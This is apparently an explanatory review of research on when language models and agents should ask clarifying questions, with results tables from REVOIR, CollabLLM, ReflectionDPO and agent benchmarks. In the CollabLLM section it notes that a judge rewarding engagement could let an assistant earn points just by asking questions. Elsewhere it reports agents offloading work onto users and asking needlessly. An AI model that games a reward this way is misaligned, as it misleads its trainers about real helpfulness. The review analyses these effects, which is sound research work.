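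Sometimes a model could avoid the choice by answering every likely interpretation at once. When asked about Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed actors from four versions. When the model used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions. The grading instructions favour such answers because they reward extra detail and don't penalise length. But a short list may still be what the user needs, as with the bartender who names all four drinks.

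Nine people from the researchers' university checked the simulated user and the grades. They read logged conversations, imagined that they had the intended meaning in mind, and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdict matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations. They would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, so real users might send fewer corrections than REVOIR received in these tests. When people preferred one of two answers, that answer also had the higher grade in 41 of 57 cases, which is modest support for score differences as small as those in the table.

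### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran the prompted version of GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before responding. Above the low setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers did not steadily improve. They found similar trends with other reasoning models, and suggest that these models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether a question would help.

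Earlier experiments suggest that reasoning models often notice that something is missing and answer anyway. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), they asked for the missing information in only about 25% of incomplete problems, and in about 50% when the prompt told them to ask. Most of their questions were the right ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with versions of the same models trained only to follow instructions. It counted a model as holding back if it asked a question or otherwise refused to guess, for example by saying "I don't know". The reasoning models were worse at holding back on unanswerable problems than at solving answerable ones, while the other versions showed the opposite pattern overall. Yet the reasoning models identified what was missing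 within about the first quarter of their reasoning. Most of the rest may have been attempts to solve the problem anyway.

Not every model that reasons will ask less. On *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support their users' control over decisions, the average score for asking clarifying questions was 24%. Four of the newest models at the time, including GPT-5 with reasoning switched on, scored between 62% and 81%, while 12 older models scored under 10%. Evidently, how developers train a model can outweigh any tendency of reasoning to suppress questions. The GPT-5.4-mini result shows only that increasing a given model's reasoning effort does not reliably make it ask when it should.

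### Making breakfast for a stranger

The second test of REVOIR used a household simulation from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025). An agent makes breakfast in a text-based kitchen for one of 16 simulated users. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and five or six of them apply to a typical task. The user answers questions about these preferences but doesn't volunteer them. A program checks which preferences the finished breakfast meets, so the score doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

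All the methods below use Llama 3.1 70B. Patel and colleagues trained the fine-tuned policy to imitate a model that had access to users' preferences. "Seen" users are those whose preferences were available in that policy's training or, for REVOIR with examples, in the prompt.

| Method | Preferences met, seen users | Preferences met, unseen users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
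| Prompted model | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples in its prompt, REVOIR met 13 to 15 percentage points more of the preferences than the fine-tuned policy and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. The 56.0% for unseen users is the fairer figure, because for seen users the examples included the user's own list of preferences.

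Much of this improvement comes from how REVOIR represents its belief. The version above lists 16 possible preferences and gives each its own probability. Another version gives probabilities to six complete sets of preferences. Without examples, that version met only 33% to 36% of preferences, no more than the prompted model, although it used the same rule for when to ask and asked about as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues don't report a version that represents belief the first way but asks no questions, so it is unclear how much the two questions contributed.

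The small number of questions also does not show that REVOIR took the penalty for asking into account. Each question subtracted 0.0005 from the score, so it was worth asking if it raised the expected share of preferences met by more than 0.05 percentage points. REVOIR nevertheless stopped after about two questions, when it still met 9.5 percentage points fewer of the unseen users' preferences than a model that was given them. Its estimate of what another answer would add may have been too low, or no single remaining question may have been useful, only a series. The researchers call one-step lookahead short-sighted and want an efficient way to look further ahead. More questions would not necessarily have helped, since the model that always asked put 22 questions to each user and did worse.

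REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it began the plan, while the fine-tuned policy could ask while cooking. The researchers consider this a handicap for REVOIR, and it probably is, because an agent may not know there are two kinds of milk until it opens the fridge. Users could not correct the breakfast, so all the evidence on learning from corrections comes from the ambiguous questions.

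### Too late, or never sent

In the *Miracle on 34th Street* example, answering first was worth 0.96 points and asking first 0.9, assuming that a wrong answer does no harm and the user always corrects it. Asking first is better if a wrong action does more than 0.15 points of harm that a correction can't undo. The experiments with corrections didn't include such harm. The only penalty for a wrong answer was for the words in the messages, although the researchers' definition of the game allows a penalty for wrong actions.

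A user can easily correct a mistaken answer about a film, but not an email sent to the wrong client. Actions that are hard to undo seem to be rare in current use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, most actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction, such as sending messages to outsiders, were irreversible. An agent could therefore often rely on users to correct it afterwards, provided that it recognises irreversible actions before it takes them.

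The user also has to notice the mistake. In the film example, if uncorrected wrong answers earned nothing, answering first would be better only if users corrected more than 83% of the wrong answers. RoomLine's callers immediately corrected only about half of its wrong implicit confirmations. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction only from how uncertain the assistant is, and leaves out the chance that the user overlooks the error. In tests, REVOIR coped well with simulated users who sometimes answered clarifying questions with unhelpful replies such as "Just go with your best guess", but that is different from accepting a wrong answer.

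*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often real people let errors pass. Its 180 participants used an assistant for everyday decisions such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock. Each received one correct plan and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, one plan had the lock arriving after two weeks when the user needed it installed within one. The requirements stayed on the screen. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the plan followed their answers.

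| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Pointed out the fault in a written request | 38% | 30% |
| Average time spent reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The difference in how often people pointed out the fault was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. After answering questions, people accepted 60% of faulty plans when the fault was in a part that a question had covered and 43% when it was elsewhere. They also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether this came from the questions or from plans that visibly matched people's answers. Participants' choices had no consequences for them, so they may have read less carefully than they would at home.

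The participants had already stated the requirements, so a better question would not have prevented these faults. A question can thus settle what the user wants but also make the user less likely to catch some other error. REVOIR counts only the first effect. Factual errors may be even harder to catch. In a pilot study, six of 21 people identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a plan that contradicted its own sources. For example, someone who asks who played Santa can tell that the assistant has picked the wrong film, but probably not that it has named the wrong actor.

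## Language models trained to ask

REVOIR and the value-of-information method build a calculation around an unchanged language model. Developers can also train the model itself to ask. Preference training, the usual way to teach a model how to reply, may discourage asking. Raters choose the better of two possible next replies in a conversation, and training then makes the model more likely to produce replies like the chosen ones.

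In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this puts questions at a disadvantage. A rater who sees "Do you mean the 1947 film or the remake?" beside a full answer can't tell how good the reply would have been once the user had answered the question. The full answer looks finished, even if it is about the wrong film. The ticket-selling manager that compared only immediate points had the same problem, because a question earns its points a turn later.

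In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Llama 3.1 8B writes one immediately, but the function also changes everything to lower case and drops common words, which the user never requested. Another version of the model first asks how the user wants the text split. A language model that graded both replies for helpfulness gave the first a higher score, although its code was wrong.

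### Labels from the next turn

Zhang and colleagues wait for the outcome before they compare replies. Suppose five people ask who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, three with the original in mind and two with the remake. Each candidate reply gets the score

S(r) = (number of users who end up with the answer they expected) / (number of users)

Answering "Edmund Gwenn" scores 0.6. Asking "Which version?" scores 1 if the model then answers all five correctly. After asking "Have you seen it?", the model would probably still answer "Edmund Gwenn" to everyone, so that question also scores 0.6. When scores are tied, the direct answer is preferred, so training favours it over asking "Have you seen it?"

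The data consist of Google searches that several people answered, and each distinct answer represents one user. For every search, the researchers rank six clarifying questions and one direct answer. They then train the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better reply in each pair relative to the worse one. A small trained model simulates the users during training and GPT-4 simulates them in the test, so that the model being trained doesn't just adapt to one simulator.

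The table gives the results on 1,960 test questions. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the model's answers match those the users expected.

| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after imitating examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked as single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
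| Always asks, questions ranked by final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, ranked by final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking by final answers taught the models to write better questions, but it taught them much less about when to ask. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask did so about 56% of the time. Asking at random at the same rate would have scored 23.4, only 0.9 points lower.

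Some of the benefit of asking may also come from hints in the simulated user's replies. For Llama 2, always asking raised the score on ambiguous questions from 16.8 to 28.2, and raised the score on unambiguous ones even more, from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear. But the simulated user has access to the answer, unlike a real person who wants to find it out. Although the researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, the remaining replies could still point towards it.

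The method does not penalize asking, except through its rule for ties, so a question that helps one user in ten ranks above a direct answer even though all ten have to reply.

### CollabLLM: a reward for the rest of the conversation

Wu and colleagues reward a reply by how well the whole conversation is likely to go. After each candidate reply, a simulated user and the model continue for up to two more turns, three times over. The reward is the average of

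R = task score − min(λ · tokens, 1) + judge's score

Tokens are the pieces of words that models read and write. The penalty rate λ is 0.0001 points per token for writing documents and 0.0005 for code and maths, so a question and reply totalling 50 tokens lose 0.025 points in a coding task. The total penalty is capped at 1 point, which a coding or maths conversation reaches at 2,000 tokens. The untrained model's maths conversations averaged 3,400 tokens, so in many of them more text probably added no further penalty.

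The last term comes from a language model that grades how engaging the assistant is. Under the instructions that Wu and colleagues print, this judge gives the highest of three grades to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". If the judge used the same instructions in training, the assistant could earn points just by asking questions. Moving up one grade would have added at least a third of a point, enough to offset the length penalty for more than 600 tokens of code or maths.

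GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It is given the finished article or the problem to solve, and is instructed to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and avoid effort. The table compares the untrained Llama 3.1 8B, the same model with a prompt that encourages questions, and the version of CollabLLM trained further with DPO on fresh simulated conversations.

| Task | Measure | Untrained | Prompted | CollabLLM |
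|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an article | Similarity to the target | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| | Tokens per conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Coding | Pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| | Tokens per conversation | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Hard maths problems | Correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| | Tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance. This is relative to low baseline scores, and in maths it means four more correct answers per hundred problems. Still, the model did better on all three tasks while writing less.

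They also tested a version trained only on coding by having it answer questions about a text. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The model had become somewhat better at telling the two apart, but also more likely to ask in general.

In the study with real users, 201 participants each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Of those who used CollabLLM, 57% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the untrained model. CollabLLM users took 10.4% less time than users of the untrained model and 15.6% less than users of the prompted one. One participant liked that CollabLLM made them "think of things you never thought of", while another complained that it asked for information they had already given. Everyone had to continue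 for at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether CollabLLM would let people finish in fewer.

### Asking for what the teacher knows

Patel and colleagues' ReflectionDPO produced the fine-tuned breakfast policy in the comparison with REVOIR. It uses two copies of a language model, a teacher and a student, and only the teacher has access to the user's preferences. The student makes breakfast, and at each step the teacher gives the action it would have taken. This method doesn't require simulating the rest of a conversation.

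Suppose the student reaches for ordinary milk and the teacher for oat milk. If the student simply copied the teacher, it would learn to serve everyone oat milk. Patel and colleagues therefore have the student write a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice, such as "What kind of milk do you like?" They measure the question's usefulness as

Δ = P(teacher's action | question and reply) − P(teacher's action)

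where both probabilities are the student's. If Δ exceeds a threshold, the training example tells the student to ask. Otherwise the example tells it to copy the teacher, provided that it already considers the teacher's action reasonably likely. If neither condition holds, the researchers drop the example. They also skip the test and copy the teacher if the student already thinks the teacher's action more likely than its own. About 37% of the resulting examples were questions.

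Without the reflection step, the student asked roughly one question per breakfast and met 16.5% of new users' preferences, far fewer than the 28.6% met by an untrained model that never asked. It had learned to copy choices but not to find out the reasons for them. STaR-GATE, an earlier method from 2024, trains a model on its own most successful conversations. In Patel and colleagues' test, a model trained this way did no better than the untrained model, perhaps because a model that rarely asks produces few good questions to learn from.

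The usefulness test resembles a value-of-information calculation, but it measures how much an answer changes the student's next action instead of how much it improves the breakfast. It also doesn't subtract anything for the trouble a question causes the user. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model asks more than it needs to.

### Charging for questions

The penalty for asking a question can depend on how hard the question is to answer. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find which functions in a program need changing, starting from a vague description of the fault. The simulated user has the full description. The model earns a bonus of 0.05 points if every question can be answered from that description. It loses 0.1 points for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require the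 user to inspect the code. A separate part of the reward covers personal preferences, such as wanting no questions at all.

After training, the share of vague requests on which the model asked a question rose from 50% to 100%, while it still seldom asked about precise ones. About 76% of its sessions demanded little effort from the user. Training without the penalty but with the other rewards lowered that share to 38%, below the untrained model's 44%. Without the penalty, the model began asking users to do its work and found the right functions slightly less often, so the penalty did not make it worse at the task.

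*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead penalizes delay with a discount factor, and reports that scoring conversations this way made them more efficient. However, a discount takes a fixed share of the reward, so a question loses ten times as many points in a task worth ten times as much. Higher stakes therefore give the model no extra reason to ask, whereas they would if each question lost a fixed number of points.

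In 2026, Rajput and Vogelstein, in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026), had the training process find the price. The designer chooses a budget d, the average number of questions allowed per task. After each batch of practice conversations, training updates the price λ:

λ ← λ + 0.1 · (average questions asked − d)

With a budget of 0.75 questions, a batch that averages 1.25 raises the penalty λ by 0.05, and a batch that averages fewer than 0.75 lowers it, though never below zero. The method counts each question separately, so putting three into one message doesn't reduce the model's total penalty.

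They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model from 2024, on programming problems with details removed or with ambiguities and contradictions added. GPT-4o-mini answered the model's questions. The table gives results on 417 new problems, with two training runs for each budget.

| Budget | Questions per problem | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | About 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
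| 0.75 | 0.72 and 0.78 | 74.8% and 76.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.86 in the better run | 76.4% and 77.8% |

With a budget of 0.75, the model asked less than before and wrote better code. With budgets of 0.25 or less, it did worse than the untrained model. Above 1.0, the penalty for asking stayed near zero and larger budgets brought no further gain.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better questions, because the same training also taught the model to program. When the trained and untrained models both asked one question, the trained model's test pass rate was still 7.1 percentage points higher. The runs vary too much to settle whether extra questions bring diminishing returns, as Rajput and Vogelstein describe. Between the better runs at 0.75 and 1.0, the pass rate rose by 1.7 points for only 0.08 more questions per problem, a larger gain per question than between 0.5 and 0.75.

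Even when the reward includes a penalty for asking, a model may not learn to ask a series of questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested models on ambiguous references in dialogue. The untrained model asked on 52% of the cases that needed no question and failed to ask on 74% of the ambiguous ones, so it would have earned a higher reward by never asking. Training helped greatly. But where three questions were necessary, a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) asked the right number only 34% of the time and mostly stopped one question short. A model trained on example dialogues asked the right number 67% of the time. One-step lookahead also leads to too few questions, but here the cause is the training.

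### A price in the prompt

All these methods fix the cost of asking before training ends. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put it in the model's instructions, where anyone can change it later. The reward is

R = accuracy − α · questions − β · words in the answer

The model can ask one question, answer the most likely meaning, or answer several meanings at once. Asking carries a penalty, α, in points on the 0-to-100 accuracy scale. With α at 20, the model should ask only if the expected gain in accuracy is more than 20 points. A second penalty, β, applies to answering several meanings, and can be high for, say, someone listening to a voice assistant.

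During training, each conversation has its own pair of penalties. For each request and pair of penalties, the procedure finds the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the request's possible meanings. The model is then trained on the best conversations that follow that sequence. Without averaging, a guess that happened to be right would score higher than a question.

| Price of a question (α) | Trained Gemma 2 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | Gemini 3 Flash, prompted |
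|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Asks 55% of the time | 24% | 34% |
| 2 | 43% | 34% | 30% |
| 20 | 18% | 50% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more clarifying questions as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer, so newer models may need less training for this. Both could answer more questions than the small trained model, but they scored far lower on ambiguous questions once the penalties were subtracted. When tested with penalties that were not used in training, the trained model asked at rates between those for the neighbouring penalties.

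The model was less reliable on individual questions. When α rose from 0 to 20, it made only 45% of the changes that the best policy would have made, and about half of its changes were right. Adjusting α therefore gives better control over how often the model asks than over which requests it asks about.

The earlier dialogue systems were easier to adjust than most of these models.

| Policy | What a question costs | How to change the cost |
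|---|---|---|
| NJFun | Nothing | Recompute the policy from the same recorded calls |
| POMDP ticket manager | 1 point per turn | Solve the POMDP again with the same model of callers |
| Value-of-information program | A number in the calculation | Change the number |
| Labels from the next turn | Nothing, but ties go to the answer | Train again |
| CollabLLM | A price per token, offset by a reward for engagement | Train again |
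| ReflectionDPO | Nothing, but a question must pass a usefulness test | Train again |
| Agent with prices for user effort | 0.1 or 0.5 points for a hard question | Train again |
| Agent with a question budget | Whatever price keeps it within the budget | Train again |
| Model with prices in its prompt | Any stated price | Change the prompt |

NJFun's designers estimated how callers respond separately from the reward for a call, so they could have added a penalty for questions and computed a new policy without collecting more calls. A trained language model's weights combine the two, so a designer who chose the wrong penalty usually has to simulate the conversations again.

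### Simulated users and real ones

The language models above, like the Cambridge restaurant system, learned from simulated users, whereas NJFun learned from real callers. A simulated user that answers too helpfully makes questions look more valuable than they are.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of user simulator affects the assistant trained with it. They trained copies of one small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model told to act like a user, which is the usual method. Another was the same model after training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The study measured the quality of whole conversations and did not penalize the assistant for asking questions.

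| Assistant's training partner | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the user trained on real messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| User trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 |

Then 283 people compared the assistants side by side on writing tasks. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, even though it had gained 20 points in simulation. They preferred the one trained with the more realistic user 58.1% of the time. Giving the role-playing user different personalities helped in automatic tests but did not close the gap, and using a larger model to play the user made no significant difference. The choice of simulator didn't matter significantly for coding and maths, probably because success there depends less on how the user behaves.

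This seems to conflict with the CollabLLM study, which also used a role-playing user and found clear benefits for real writers. Suh and colleagues followed that study's procedure, but their assistant was smaller and their reward had no penalty for length. Their participants judged pairs of replies, whereas the CollabLLM participants rated a single assistant. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. At the least, a high score with the simulator used in training is poor evidence that people will benefit.

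Simulators can also misestimate how much effort a question takes to answer. Sun and colleagues had 33 programmers try their trained agent on real software faults. The programmers rated it above the untrained model, 3.75 to 3.45, and judged the number of questions about right in 79% of sessions. But it asked them more high-effort questions than the untrained model, although such questions had been rare in training. Some complained that it asked too much or kept asking for details they didn't have. The researchers partly attributed this to the simulator's estimates of effort.

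The best evidence that simulated practice can transfer comes from Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took detailed descriptions of images, hid parts of them and rewarded an assistant for the share of hidden details it recovered. The simulated users sometimes ran out of patience, and the assistant couldn't predict when. Questions carried no penalty, but a trivial one could use up the last chance to ask something important.

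In a preregistered study by Pranav M R and colleagues, 76 people used the trained and untrained assistants in 456 sessions to reproduce a reference image. They wrote their own requests and stopped when they liked. With the trained assistant, their images matched the reference significantly better, after fewer questions and in less time. Qian and colleagues had also reported that their models did well with real people, but Pranav M R and colleagues point out that this test had only five participants. The 76 participants, much like the simulated users, had a definite image to describe. People with only a rough idea of the picture they want may not be able to answer detailed questions, such as what a table is made of.

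## Tool-using agents: what to ask and when in the task

An agent books travel or edits files through tool calls, which are commands with named arguments. A flight-booking tool, for example, needs an origin, a destination, a date, a seat class and a payment card. Early telephone systems had similar fields, called slots, and asked the caller about each empty one. Their designers wrote the slots by hand for a single service. An agent may have dozens of tools, but each comes with a description that lists its arguments and often their allowed values.

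Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, use these descriptions to calculate the agent's belief. A language model drafts the tool call and marks any argument it can't fill in. The probability that a completed call is the one the user wants is then a product with one factor per argument:

- 1 if the draft already has a value for the argument
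- 1/n if the value is missing and there are n possible values
- 0.0001 if the value is missing and the possibilities are unlimited, as with free text

Counting values this way avoids asking the model for probabilities, which were badly inflated in the customer-service experiments. It also lets the agent use what it can look up. If a user says "call Alex from work" and only one Alex in the contact list has a work number, only one value fits and the agent doesn't need to ask. The weak point is the first factor, because if the model fills in "economy" without being told, that guess counts as certain and the agent won't ask about it.

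### Seat class or payment card

Suppose a user asks for a flight from Austin to Boston on March 14 but doesn't mention a seat class or a card. There are three classes, and the user has five cards on file. That makes 15 possible bookings, each with a probability of 1/15, or 0.067.

Suri and colleagues value a question by how much it is expected to raise the probability of the best call. This is the one-step value of information when exactly the right call earns a reward of 1 and any other call earns 0. The last column below instead uses invented losses of 10 points for the wrong class and 1 point for the wrong card.

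| Question | Probability of the best call afterwards | Value by Suri and colleagues' rule | Value with unequal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which class? | 0.20 | 0.13 | 6.7 points |
| Which card? | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.8 points |
| Which class and which card? | 1.00 | 0.93 | 7.5 points |

Of the two single questions, the rule ranks the one about the card higher because there are more cards than classes, but a traveller would care far more about the class. If the penalty were 1 point for each item asked about, the agent should ask only about the class and charge any card. The rule also gives all three classes equal probability. If nine in ten of this user's earlier flights were in economy, the question about class would be worth only 1 point, about the same as the penalty for asking it.

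The rule subtracts a penalty of 0.5 for each time the agent has already asked about an argument, so the first question about each argument has no penalty. The agent stops asking when the best remaining score is less than a tenth of the probability of its best call. It also stops when it is certain enough to act or reaches a limit on questions.

A first question about a missing argument always passes the score-based test. If the argument has n equally likely values, learning the right one multiplies the probability of the best call by n, so the gain is at least as large as the original probability and at least ten times the cut-off. The agent will therefore normally ask once about every missing argument, however trivial, and the penalty affects only repeat questions. Suppose the agent knows the card and the user answers the question about class with "not first", which leaves two classes. Asking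 again would raise the probability from 0.5 to 1, but the penalty cancels the gain, so the agent picks one of the two at random.

### Fewer questions, including needless ones

Suri and colleagues tested the method on 716 tasks with 92 tools for jobs such as editing documents, trading shares and booking travel. A language model that knew the right tool calls played the user. The table shows results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Coverage is the share of tool calls that had the right arguments.

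| Method | Coverage, incomplete requests | Questions | Coverage, complete requests | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
| Same agent, prompted with the tools' possible values | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
| Suri and colleagues' method | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

Most of the gain in coverage on incomplete requests came from telling the agent which values the tools accept. The calculation added another four percentage points and nearly halved the number of questions. Some of that reduction may come from asking about several arguments at once, since the rule favours this and each such question still counts as one.

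The method was much less successful at recognising when no question was needed. It asked an average of 1.08 questions when a request was already complete, only slightly fewer than the 1.39 it asked when a request was incomplete.

The same belief can also serve as a training signal. Suri and colleagues trained small models to choose between asking, calling a tool, declining and answering directly. They multiplied the reward for a tool call by the agent's certainty, and the reward for a question by 1 minus that certainty. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 36.5% to 65.2%, while the same training without the weighting raised it to 55.0%. But the benefit depends heavily on the test method. When they scored the model by the probabilities it gave to the four options, accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.9%.

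### What a late answer is worth

A booking takes a few tool calls, so it makes little difference whether the agent asks about the class first or last. Timing matters more in a long task, where an agent may spend 30 actions building a quarterly report by calendar quarter before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters.

An agent that asks late may have to throw away finished work, or patch it and introduce new errors. A telephone system had almost no work to lose by asking late, because a wrong city affected only the conversation until the system issued the ticket. Even when a wrong word made Higgins, the system for walking directions, restart its search, the restart wasted only some talk.

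To see how this changes the decision, suppose interrupting the user is as bad as wasting four actions, and the agent estimates a 30% chance that the user means fiscal quarters.

| When the agent asks | Expected cost, in actions |
|---|---|
| At once | 4 |
| After reading the company's files, which settle the matter half the time | 2 |
| After 20 actions of building the report | 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 10 |

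The second line assumes the agent has to read the files anyway. Waiting to ask is useful while the agent is only reading, but it risks wasted work once the agent starts to build.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer falls during real agent runs. They took 84 tasks with some information removed, from three benchmarks:

- 36 tasks that use various online tools and take 6 to 20 actions
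- 30 office tasks in a simulated company, which take 6 to 49 actions
- 18 code repairs, which take 1 to 121 actions

The missing information was the goal (what to deliver), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or limit) or context. The agents could not ask questions. Instead, the researchers inserted a message with the missing fact, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model needed when it had full instructions.

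The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, plus DeepSeek V3.2 for the online tools. Each model tried each task three times per condition. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Missing information | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, online tools | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
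| Input, online tools | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, code repair | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, code repair | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| Constraint, code repair | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

With online tools, learning the goal at the start raised success by 40 percentage points. The gain was still 38 points when the message came 10% of the way through the task, but it fell to 10 points at 30% and to zero by 70%. In one of these tasks, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, but the models chose JSON by default. When the message about CSV came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

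Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a limit on the value V of an answer that arrives at time t:

V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing fact. They expected it to rise quickly for goals, which affect everything the agent does, and slowly for inputs, which affect only the steps that use the data. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. This assumption suits sending an email better than writing a program, which the agent can still edit. In the code repairs, even providing the goal 90% of the way through the task recovered about two thirds of the possible improvement.

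The abstract's conclusions are stronger than these numbers support. According to the abstract, goal information loses nearly all its value after 10% of the task, which is roughly true with the online tools but not in code repair. The abstract also states that input information keeps its value until about halfway, but with online tools, an input that arrived at 30% or 50% improved success by only 3 points, or about one case in 28. It further states that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but in code repair, goals, inputs and constraints all helped even at 90%. The only clear drop below "never told" in the table is for inputs at 90% with online tools, a difference of about two cases.

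The other results are less informative. Agents failed most office tasks even with full instructions, so timing could make little difference there. Missing constraints didn't affect success with online tools, and very few tasks lacked context. The code repairs may also understate the effect of delay, because some needed only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment.

A second measure counts the actions that the model took before the message but did not take when it had full instructions. In the office tasks, these rose from none at the 10% point to 22% at the 90% point. In code repair, they rose from 0.7 actions to 10.4. Some of these actions were useful exploration, so the figures are an upper limit on wasted work.

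### When agents ask by themselves

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on incomplete office tasks in which three of the models could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, although every model's prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to ask.

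These questions came late by the standard of the online-tool tasks. It is unclear whether the delay did any harm here, because in the office tasks a goal supplied early helped no more than one supplied late. Every task lacked some information, so asking in half of them is not obviously too much, although Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of sessions and Claude 11%, but the models differ in too many other ways to blame the gap on GPT-5.2's questions.

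### Coding agents with half an issue

Software bugs are a natural test because real reports often leave out information a programmer needs. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 well-described bugs from real projects and had GPT-4o shorten the descriptions, mostly by removing code and error messages. Each agent worked with the full description, the short one, or the short one plus a simulated user who had the full text.

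When the agents had to ask, they solved significantly more problems than with the short description alone, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full description, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Claude Sonnet 4's average number of steps rose from 65 to 75 when it had to ask.

The agents were much worse at deciding whether to ask. In another test, each description was either full or shortened, and asking was optional. A neutral prompt told the agents they could ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one told them asking was critical to success.

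| Model | Failed to ask, neutral prompt | Asked needlessly, neutral prompt | Failed to ask, strong prompt | Asked needlessly, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

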